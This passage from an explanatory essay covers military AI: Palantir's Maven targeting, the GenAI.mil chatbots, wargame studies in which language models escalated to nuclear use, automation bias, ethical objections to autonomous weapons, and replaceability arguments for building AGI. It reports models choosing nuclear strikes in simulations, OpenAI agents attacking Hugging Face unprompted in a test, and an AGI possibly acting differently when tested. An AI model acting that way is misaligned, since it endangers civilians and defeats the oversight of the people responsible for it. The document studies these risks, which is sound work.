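3. Another program suggests which aircraft or other weapon should attack each target, and with what munition.
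4. A human accepts or rejects the suggestion.

The account of the last step comes partly from Palantir itself. The company says that its software does not decide to use lethal force and that people select and approve the targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian article that draws on Reuters.

A mistake can enter at any step. If a database still lists a clinic as the barracks it used to be, the software may recognise the building correctly and still recommend it as a target. An officer who checks the recommendation against the same database will see nothing wrong.

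People may also have too little time to check an AI system's recommendations. In March 2026 the head of the agency that then oversaw Maven said it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If each check took five minutes, more than 80 officers would have to work at once to keep up. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly needed only about 20 people to match the work of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. Twenty people checking 1,000 recommendations an hour would have an average of 72 seconds for each. No source claims that the corps worked at that rate, and a unit can ignore most of what the software suggests. But the staff savings that make Maven attractive also leave fewer people to check its recommendations.

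### Chatbots for three million people

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal mainly serves office work. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that the department cleared its versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified information and intends ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration. The one-week figure in Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, exceeds the 1.7 million reported for the whole period since the launch, so either use jumped or the department counted differently.

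A chatbot that never sees a target list can still influence a decision about force, for example by leaving a doubt out of a summary that a commander reads. This influence will matter more if the portal handles classified information. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon's AI chief wants to extend the portal to higher classification levels. According to Graham, the chief has also rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

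### What has AI done in recent wars?

American forces used Maven in the 2026 war against Iran, according to several press reports. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven gave senior commanders information within minutes, when it used to take hours or days. Tom's Hardware repeats a report that Maven helped process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

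The effect on the fighting is much less certain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that after three weeks the United States was striking 300 to 500 targets a day. This figure does not show how many of the targets were suggested by Maven or how many were mistakes. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) assumes that Maven played a central role, but notes that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance.

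Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports said operators had only seconds to judge Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, citing a later Washington Post investigation, and say the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, giving operators more time would not have been enough to prevent the doubtful strikes, because the commanders' own rules allowed them. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems combine battlefield data and also make recommendations.

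Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who thinks the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That opinion does not establish that AI chose the school. To find out, an investigator would need to know where the coordinates came from, who checked them and what the software displayed.

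*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. It finds that civilian harm increased when the technology arrived, and no evidence that AI reduced it. This counts against the promise that AI would make strikes less harmful to civilians, but the timing alone does not prove that the software caused the increase. Commanders might also have attacked more often or accepted more risk.

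### Early war games with language models

Researchers can test advice about war more freely in simulations. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run fictional nations. Most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

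Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. They wrote that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and changed significantly with the scenario. Later accounts sometimes overstate this by calling the models significantly more aggressive. The comparison with people is valuable because a model that escalates is a worse adviser only if human experts would have done better.

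### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London gave newer models a longer and more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model faced each of the others six times and itself once, in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through conventional operations to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the game replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one without notifying the opponent.

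At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2 playing itself. In 16 games at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The table shows how often each model reached these levels:

| | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
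| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

Nuclear threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, but no model chose one, even when it was losing badly.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour a lot. It was cautious without one and lost all four of its games against other models, but when it faced a deadline it won six games out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. An army that had tested it only in crises without a time limit might have concluded that it was safe. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

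The rules partly explain these results. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and a big enough gain won the game. A concession therefore put a side at an immediate disadvantage, while civilian deaths did not affect the score. Some prompts included a warning to the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. The character sketch for one of the two leaders also described him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The games show that the models' safety training did not reliably prevent them from choosing nuclear weapons when the game rewarded it, but the 95% figure is not an estimate of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in real crises.

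### New tests, different answers

CSIS and the data company Scale AI published a much larger test in August 2026. It used single questions instead of long games, and mostly different models, so it is not a replication. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

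Each model chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of its answers, mostly as threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a nuclear attack more often than any other model, though in only 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. These rates are far below those in Payne's games, partly because his games gave each model many chances to escalate and an opponent that was also escalating.

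The answers were also inconsistent. When a model answered the same crisis question five times, with the options in a different order each time, it gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. A commander who asked twice might get two different recommendations. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. This may reflect a sensible view of North Korean strategy or a stereotype, and the results don't show which.

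The language in which a model reasons can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models to win a game in which their side had nuclear weapons, the other side had none, and retaliation was impossible. In a version where the model's side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English but in none in Japanese. When the English prompt also required the model to do all its reasoning in English, the launch rate rose to 93%. When it required reasoning in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

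GPT-5.2, which had been cautious in Payne's games without deadlines, launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs in every condition. The two games rewarded different behavior, since launching was always the winning move in Touchent's. It is therefore risky to call a model a hawk or a dove based on one experiment. Findings also become outdated quickly. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a paper dated February, and by August Touchent was testing version 4.6.

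Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the United States and China affirmed this together in 2024. A model could still advise the people who make that decision. None of these three experiments in 2026 included a person who could accept or reject the model's proposals.

### Do people accept a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, for example by accepting a wrong suggestion that one could have checked. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

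Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both in a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could then change their answer after receiving a suggestion, which might be wrong, from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst. Automation bias was a particular problem among people who knew a little about AI, so it did not simply fall as knowledge increased.

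In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in the same experiment. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets had an 8.3% chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer, against 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether human or machine, was described as thoroughly tested.

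This is encouraging, but the cadets were answering a survey for a little course credit, and one of the researchers works at West Point. The cadets also had military training and knew more about AI than the civilians, so the study cannot show what made them more careful.

The result for algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. But the number of rounds analysed is close to the total in which an AI gave advice, so the figure seems to include people who kept their answer because it was already right, not because they distrusted the AI.

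Bias may also be greater with Maven than in this experiment, because the cadets made up their own minds before they saw any advice, whereas a Maven user looks at a picture on which the software has already drawn a yellow box. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more such errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. As Maven improves, its users may therefore become less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

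### Could AI advice prevent mistakes?

People make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed. If they had trusted the system, they might not have fired.

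In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office. Software that checked the coordinates against a current list of embassies could have flagged the error, but with the planners' outdated records it would have approved the target faster.

In a slower crisis, a language model could also help staff find an innocent explanation for a rival's troop movements or identify a plan's assumptions. It would not have to recommend anything. If it did, staff could use its instability by asking the same question several times, with different wording and deadlines, and showing the commander how far the answers disagreed.

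The best protection against automation bias may be to copy the experiment and have officers record their own judgement before they see the software's. The army would then learn how often each was right. But this takes time, and much of Maven's value is its speed. A commander who believed the enemy was skipping this step would be tempted to skip it too.

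## What moral objections are there to using advanced AI in war?

Critics object that AI weapons may leave nobody to blame for wrongful deaths, treat people as things, break the laws of war, make wars easier to start and help governments repress their own citizens. Better technology could remove most of the worry about the laws of war, but it would do much less to address the other objections, and it could make wars even easier to start and repression more likely. Most of the arguments concern autonomous weapons, but some apply equally when an officer approves whatever the software suggests.

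### Who is to blame?

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft correctly identifies them but bombs them anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly be tried for what the aircraft did. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap.

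The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people. If it learns from experience, it will also come to do things they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commander seems fairer, but it becomes less fair the more the machine chooses its own targets. A gunner who knows that shells may land off target is responsible when they do, but shells do not choose where to land. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer, and in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make real choices but cannot be held fully responsible for them.

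He argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe that even to our enemies. He accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) replies that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. Sparrow's child soldiers are a good answer, because they make genuine decisions without bearing responsibility for them. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* offers a more practical reply, which is that courts already know how to deal with people who act through others. Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), written for the United Nations, lists several remedies. An army could name the responsible person before each mission, divide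 responsibility among several people, or record every attack and review every death. Governments could also accept more of the liability.

These measures would ensure that someone had to explain a death and pay compensation, although there would not always be someone who deserved to go to prison. A commander who used a badly tested weapon would be reckless, and so responsible for the death. But if the weapon had passed every reasonable test, an officer who had agreed in advance to take the blame would be little more than a scapegoat.

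OpenAI's agents came close to Sparrow's case when they attacked Hugging Face, since nobody had told them to. But OpenAI had set up the test badly, so human failings behind the attack are easy to find. The responsibility gap is probably narrower than Sparrow suggests, at least while developers still make such basic mistakes.

### Does it matter what does the killing?

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that a human must make an informed decision before every use of lethal force, even if a machine would measurably do better. Soldiers who have authority to kill also have a duty to consider the lives they may take, and they can pass that duty only to another responsible person. Asaro compares this to a trial, where a defendant has a right to have people weigh the evidence even if a program would make fewer errors than a judge. If software can tell civilians from soldiers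 better than people can, he thinks it should advise the person who makes the decision.

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) separates whether machines can choose targets properly from whether they should. He thinks they should not have power of life and death even over enemy fighters. In his UN report, Heyns adds that soldiers are capable of depravity but also of mercy that no rule requires. A machine built to meet the minimum standard will never exceed it. Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce people to data points and that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life.

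In the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the Swiss diplomat and philosopher Ariadna Pop gives the best reply to the claim that these weapons violate human dignity. Pop points out that missiles do not understand the value of life either. If killing people violates their dignity because it takes away their power to choose, then every weapon violates it. Pop also doubts that being killed by something of lower rank violates human dignity, because a fatal virus would then violate it too.

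Asaro could answer that a person chose the missile's target. A missile does differ from an autonomous weapon in this way, but some older weapons do not. Nobody chooses who will step on a mine, and a gunner who shells a wood may know nothing about the people in it. Heyns accepts the comparison with mines and thinks it counts against both mines and autonomous weapons. But if dignity requires someone to consider each victim, much of ordinary warfare violates it too.

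The dignity argument is more persuasive as a demand that the people who use the weapon first think about who might die and why. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons also dehumanise those who use them, because killing becomes an authorised routine and moral restraint wears away. This could happen even when a human formally makes each decision, as with an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day.

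### Can a machine follow the laws of war?

Three rules of international humanitarian law matter most here. The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that do not discriminate between civilians and fighters. A machine can already apply it in simple cases. Israel's Harpy, for instance, looks for radar transmitters, which few civilians have.

People are harder to classify. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. According to ICRC guidelines that Asaro describes, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A farmer driving a truck may be a lawful target if he is taking shells to a gun crew, but not if he is taking flour to a village. A machine would need to understand what he was doing as well as recognise the truck. It would also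 have to recognise soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software might count the people near a bridge better than an officer could. But there is no agreement on how many civilian lives a bridge is worth, and its military value may change within hours as an enemy column approaches. Lawyers therefore ask what a reasonable commander would have decided. Some experts cited by Heyns would leave this judgement to commanders, at least at first, and give machines other parts of the task.

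The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, for example by choosing a smaller bomb or a different time. A machine may be very good at this because it can circle for hours or move closer without fear. It must also notice unexpected events, such as a funeral procession turning into the road.

### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

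The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that robots need only obey these rules better than soldiers do, not perfectly. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself. It feels no anger and takes no revenge, and it might report crimes that its human comrades would cover up. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) gives one of his examples, in which a robot pilot holds its fire on a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered, then later attacks another tank in a more remote place.

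Arkin cites a 2006 US Army report on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. When asked whether they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would.

These figures show that soldiers often fall short, but not that robots would do better. Arkin himself lists unsolved problems, including how to turn the law into rules a computer can use and how to recognise civilians reliably. In *Counterpoint*, he would limit such weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing a room or stopping a sniper, and to intense wars between states.

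Asaro objects that the comparison is unfair, because someone who controls a drone from a distant base is not in danger either and could use the same software for advice. Autonomous weapons should therefore be compared with a safe, well-informed human rather than a frightened soldier. Arkin might answer that distance has its own dangers, since he also worries that remote operators become numb to killing. Arkin's argument is stronger for crimes of panic and revenge than for crimes that a government orders, because a soldier may refuse to shoot prisoners out of pity, while a robot will shoot them unless its makers designed it not to.

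### Would leaders go to war more readily?

People hesitate to go to war because they do not want to die, lose relatives or kill. Heyns thinks a side with autonomous weapons would feel all three inhibitions less. He also notes that if the public would never have accepted a ground invasion, the alternative to a robot attack may have been no attack at all, although supporters often present robot attacks as a cheaper substitute for an invasion.

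More wars could cancel out the lives saved in each one. If autonomous weapons cut deaths per war by 40% but led to twice as many wars, total deaths would rise by 20%. Heyns gives good reasons to expect some effect of this kind, but he does not measure it.

One reply is that body armour and guided bombs also protect soldiers, and few people think armies should give them up to keep war frightening. Heyns answers that removing a risk is different from reducing it, because a war in which only one side can die is closer to an execution. He adds that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at may attack civilians instead. But lower risk could also make governments more willing to intervene against atrocities. In 1994, foreign governments afraid of losing soldiers did little to stop the genocide in Rwanda.

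This objection matters most when a powerful country faces a weak one. The United States and China would still fear nuclear war with each other even if no soldier on either side were in danger.

### Surveillance and repression at home

Technology built for war is rarely used only in war. Software that finds insurgents by analysing their phone calls and journeys could find strike organisers in the same way. Heyns warns that governments could use armed robots against protesters. The rules on lethal force are also stricter for police than for armies. A soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy, whereas police should use lethal force only when it is necessary to protect life.

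Defenders can reply that police robots might kill fewer people. An officer who fears for his life may shoot, while a robot could wait or immobilise the suspect. It could also record everything it did. These would be real benefits in a country with independent courts. But a government that wanted to crush its opponents could delete the recordings, and it would no longer need thousands of police officers willing to fire on a crowd.

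### A vehicle near a school

Suppose a drone films a pickup truck 60 metres from a village school at 11:40. Two men are loading long metal tubes. The army believes a rocket crew is nearby, and lessons end at noon.

In the first version, an officer decides alone whether to fire. The tubes could be rockets or irrigation pipes. She lost a friend to a rocket yesterday, so she is inclined to see rockets. But she notices the men letting a child climb onto the truck, which seems odd for a rocket crew, so she waits. If she had fired and been wrong, investigators could have asked her what she saw and why she hurried.

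Now suppose software recommends the strike and she has about a minute to approve it. The software puts the probability that the truck carries rockets at 92%. It predicts no civilian deaths, because its records list the school as closed. Her screen shows the marked truck and both estimates, but not the child or the age of the records. Even if the 92% is accurate, about four in every 50 such recommendations will be wrong. If she approves the strike, she is formally responsible for it, but she has checked only that the software reported a high probability. Sparrow foresaw this problem for fighter pilots whose computers interpret the radar for them. Asaro says that an officer with no time to think may be no better than an automaton.

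In the last version, a machine decides whether to attack. That morning a commander authorised it to attack rocket crews anywhere within 20 kilometres, provided it expected no more than two civilian deaths. It may follow the truck out of the village and attack on an empty road, or find out that the tubes are pipes. But if it calculates that the men are about to launch and that two children will probably die, it will strike beside the school. Nobody will have decided that stopping these rockets was worth those children's lives, because the commander set the limit hours earlier without knowing that a school would be involved.

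Which of these arrangements is safest depends on the circumstances. The officer may save lives by paying attention to the child if the tubes are pipes, but a machine that waits may save more if they are rockets and she is too angry to wait.

### What if an AGI judged better than any officer?

Heyns suggests a test of whether machines can choose targets properly. Experts would look at the results of attacks by humans and machines and try to tell which was which. An AGI that consistently matched or beat people would overcome most of the objection based on the laws of war. It might be better than most commanders at predicting what a reasonable commander would decide. People would still disagree about how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and a system that knew it was being tested might behave differently in a real war.

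The responsibility gap could widen, because commanders would understand even less of what their weapon was doing. Blame might also shift to officers who ignored an AGI's advice. If the AGI warned that a building was full of families, bombing the building anyway would look worse than it does today. The AGI could take the blame only if it could suffer in a way that mattered morally. Sparrow points out that it would then be a kind of person, so sending it to die in place of soldiers would no longer spare anyone.

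The dignity objection would still apply to an AGI, but upholding it could mean accepting more civilian deaths. Suppose a campaign run by officers would kill 100 civilians and one run by an AGI would kill 60. Heyns considers the possibility that machines could save many lives, and still concludes that humans must decide. That would be hard to explain to the families of the 40 additional victims. Asaro's proposal to use the machine as an adviser would save most of those 40 if officers had time to consider its advice. Pop's question would also become harder to avoid, because it is unclear why an AGI that understood the value of life should rank below the people it was judging.

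Better judgement would not make war less tempting. A government that expected its AGI to win quickly, with few losses, would have one less reason to hold back, and its leaders could ignore any warning from the AGI that the war would go badly. Better judgement would not prevent repression either, since a system that was excellent at identifying people could also be used to identify dissidents. An AGI that refused unlawful orders would be some protection, but its makers would have to decide which orders it should refuse, and a government might not buy a weapon that could disobey.

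### Why human control could become a formality

Many critics now ask for "meaningful human control". According to *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, the main campaign against autonomous weapons has apparently shifted its focus from a ban to this demand. Heyns considers control meaningful if humans really make the decisions, so that someone is accountable when things go wrong. Asaro adds that these people need training, good information and enough time to think.

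Heyns notes that a supervisor with the power to override a fast weapon may be unable to use that power, because the weapon has acted before he can understand what it is doing. Sparrow expects armies to remove the supervisor eventually, because weapons that wait for permission would lose to weapons that don't, and because the radio link to the supervisor is an obvious target. Once one country removed its supervisors, others would have a strong incentive to do the same.

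Human review can also become a formality when there is plenty of time, if the machine is better informed than the reviewer. Suppose an AGI correctly judges whether a target is lawful 99% of the time, an officer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that the AGI is right and the officer wrong is 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099, and the probability of the reverse is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. The AGI is therefore right in 11 out of 12 disagreements. A conscientious officer who knew this would nearly always defer to it, and after a few months the review would be a formality.

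An officer's veto could still be useful if the army attacked only when she and the AGI agreed. With the same figures, the chance of attacking an unlawful target would fall from 1% to 0.1%. But the army would also pass up about 11% of lawful targets, compared with 1% if the AGI decided alone. The benefit would largely disappear if the officer saw only the evidence that the AGI had selected, because she would tend to repeat its mistakes.

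Whether armies accept that drawback depends partly on how they see the race. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell writes that some people would reinterpret legal and moral rules that slow a country down, while others think security depends on keeping those rules. Asaro calls it pernicious to assume that autonomous weapons are inevitable, because the assumption makes a ban look pointless before anyone has discussed whether the weapons are acceptable.

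People could keep more control over decisions that do not have to be made in seconds. Before a mission, a commander can limit where the system may go, how long it may operate and what it may attack. She may be unable to judge each strike as well as an AGI, but she has time to decide whether to send the system near a village.

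## Does "someone else will build it" justify building it?

Even if some state is certain to build AGI, that alone does not justify any particular person, company or country in helping. Joining the work can make AGI arrive sooner or make it more dangerous. A careful builder can argue that it would do less harm than whoever took its place, but whether that is true depends on how its competitors respond, and builders have a strong interest in judging that response in their own favour.

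### George's job offer

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the standard example for his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and has small children, and the family is struggling because his wife has to go out to work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would probably work on the weapons more eagerly.

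An engineer who fears AGI but has an offer from a company that is building it faces a similar choice. The phrase "someone else will build it" can express three different claims:

1. My refusal would change nothing.
2. My taking part would make the outcome better.
3. I am therefore not to blame.

If refusing the job would change nothing, George cannot improve anything by accepting it. The older chemist's first two claims are consistent only because the laboratory's existence is a separate matter from the timing of its weapons. The laboratory will exist whatever George does, but its weapons may arrive later if he works on them instead of someone else.

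Neither claim settles the question of blame. A contract killer is still a murderer even if he knows his client would hire someone else. The philosopher Jonathan Glover uses this example in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He points out that somebody will always be willing to work as a killer or a police torturer, so the excuse that someone else would do it would cover almost any crime.

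### What a consequentialist would say

Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. Williams thinks utilitarians, who want the results to be as good as possible for everyone, would find it obvious that George should take the job. If he did, the research would go more slowly and his family would be better off.

Glover is a consequentialist himself, but he thinks George should consider wider consequences. George might find more useful research elsewhere, while the other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. Colleagues who respect him might think better of weapons research if he joined, and worse of it if he refused on principle. If he took the job in order to work slowly, he would have to deceive his employer every day, which could make it harder to stay honest in the rest of his life.

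Williams distrusts this kind of argument, suspecting that people sometimes accept far-fetched claims about side effects because they lead to the respectable answer. Glover concedes that side effects will not always decide the matter. For example, an unknown chemist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody by refusing.

Glover has a stronger reply to people who say that their own contribution is too small to matter. He imagines 100 bandits raiding a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each takes just one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, which is as bad as stealing one whole lunch.

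This reasoning does not apply to all-or-nothing outcomes. If a candidate is already winning an election by a thousand votes, one more vote does not change the result. Whether anyone ever builds AGI is also all-or-nothing, so one engineer may make no difference to it. But the date of its arrival is a matter of degree. If 5,000 engineers together bring AGI forward by five years, each brings it forward by about nine hours on average, which leaves everyone on Earth nine fewer hours to prepare.

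Some people would instead ask what would happen if everybody did the same, but Glover doubts that this helps. A full description of George's choice includes the fact that a replacement is waiting, and once the question includes that fact, it usually has the same answer as before. Leaving out what others will do can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off, for example, might reason that everyone ought to disarm, disarm alone and be destroyed. Supporters of racing make much the same point about AGI.

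### Integrity and strict duties

Williams objects that consequentialism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, an idea he connects closely with integrity. An engineer who believes a rival will build a dangerous AGI could therefore still have a reason not to build one herself.

In Williams's second example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots the other one. Williams says that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. A government that claims its rival has left it no choice but to race is also hiding the fact that it chose to race, though the rival's behaviour may be a good reason for that choice.

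Williams claims only that the answer is less obvious than utilitarians think, not that Jim must refuse. Utilitarians may call Jim squeamish if he refuses, because nineteen more people would die so that he could avoid killing one himself. Williams replies that Jim's revulsion expresses a belief that shooting the man would be wrong, and that calling it squeamish does not show the belief is false.

Glover answers that people can reconsider such feelings without losing their integrity. Someone disgusted by animal experiments may decide, after considering their medical value, that the first reaction was too strong. Glover also warns against confusing admirable people with right actions. If Jim simply could not bring himself to shoot, he would be showing a fine quality that had too much power over him. If he explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and was protecting his integrity,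 he would look self-absorbed.

A believer in strict duties thinks some acts are wrong whatever the results, so it does not matter who would take George's place. Such a duty is easy to state for chemical weapons, which exist to poison people, but harder to state for AGI, which could also cure diseases. One possible duty is never to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent. This would forbid a company from building a system it thought had a 10% chance of escaping control, even if a rival would otherwise build one with a 20% chance.

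Glover objects that absolute bans must rest on intuition or authority, and that nobody has worked out a convincing list of them or a way to settle conflicts between them. Following a ban can also have terrible results. If George's replacement invented a weapon that killed millions, most people would think that relevant to George's choice. But a small difference in results does not seem enough to justify a terrible act. Hardly anyone thinks a guard should torture a prisoner because the next guard would do it for a minute longer.

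### How a careful company can make a race worse

Suppose a careless company would build AGI in 12 years, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A more careful company decides to compete with it. The contest attracts investors and frightens the careless company into hurrying, so the first AGI arrives after eight years. Because everyone has had less time to prepare, the risk is now 18% if the careful company wins and 35% if the careless one does. If the careful company has a 70% chance of winning, the overall risk is

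0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 35% ≈ 23%.

By joining the race, the careful company has brought AGI forward by four years and raised the risk from 20% to 23%, even though somebody would have built AGI anyway and the company is both safer than its competitor and more likely to win. Its entry would reduce the risk only if its chance of winning were above about 88%.

Now suppose the careless company would have finished in eight years anyway, with a 35% risk. The careful company then does a lot of good by joining, because it cuts the risk to 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show that predicting someone else will build AGI is not enough to justify joining. A company also has to know how much its entry would speed up the others.

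### "Better us than others"

Frontier developers have relied on this argument from the beginning. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic, which argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, founded xAI in 2023 and said he would have preferred to pause advanced AI but did not think a pause was realistic.

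Three companies that distrusted the existing developers have therefore joined the competition, and there is some evidence that this sped it up. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and a few months later the company merged its two main AI laboratories. This suggests that a single company can make the others hurry. Anthropic had held back an early version of its own chatbot that year, partly because it feared starting a race. Its restraint did not prevent one, which supports the view that a single cautious company cannot stop the others.

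Developers can reply that a company at the frontier can study the most capable models, show that precautions are practical and advise governments. These advantages are real only if the company behaves differently from the one that might otherwise have taken its place. Its claim to do so would be more believable if it said in advance when it would stop. OpenAI's 2018 charter partly did this by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

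The replaceability argument can also weaken such promises. Anthropic's current policy of not pausing without a significant lead is understandable, since a pause might let a less careful competitor overtake it. But if every leading company followed the same rule and none was far ahead, none would have to pause. Dario Amodei's call for an organised slowdown is a better answer, because it addresses the competition that makes pausing alone unattractive.

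### Why Rotblat left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, faced George's choice in real life. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he says he joined the work on the atomic bomb only because he was afraid that Germany would build one. He had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler by threatening retaliation. According to an extract from his memoir in *leaving manhatten project* (2005), he never imagined that they would use it, even against Germany.

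Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb began to weaken in March 1944. Over dinner at Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and that he felt Groves was betraying an ally. Late that year, when it became clear that the Germans had given up their own project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

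Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, but they stayed. He writes that the most common reason was scientific curiosity, as they wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they discussed its use. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers if they left. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

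Once the German threat had gone, most of the scientists who stayed found a new reason to build the bomb. Someone who joins an AGI project because of China could guard against doing the same by deciding at the start what evidence about China would make them leave.

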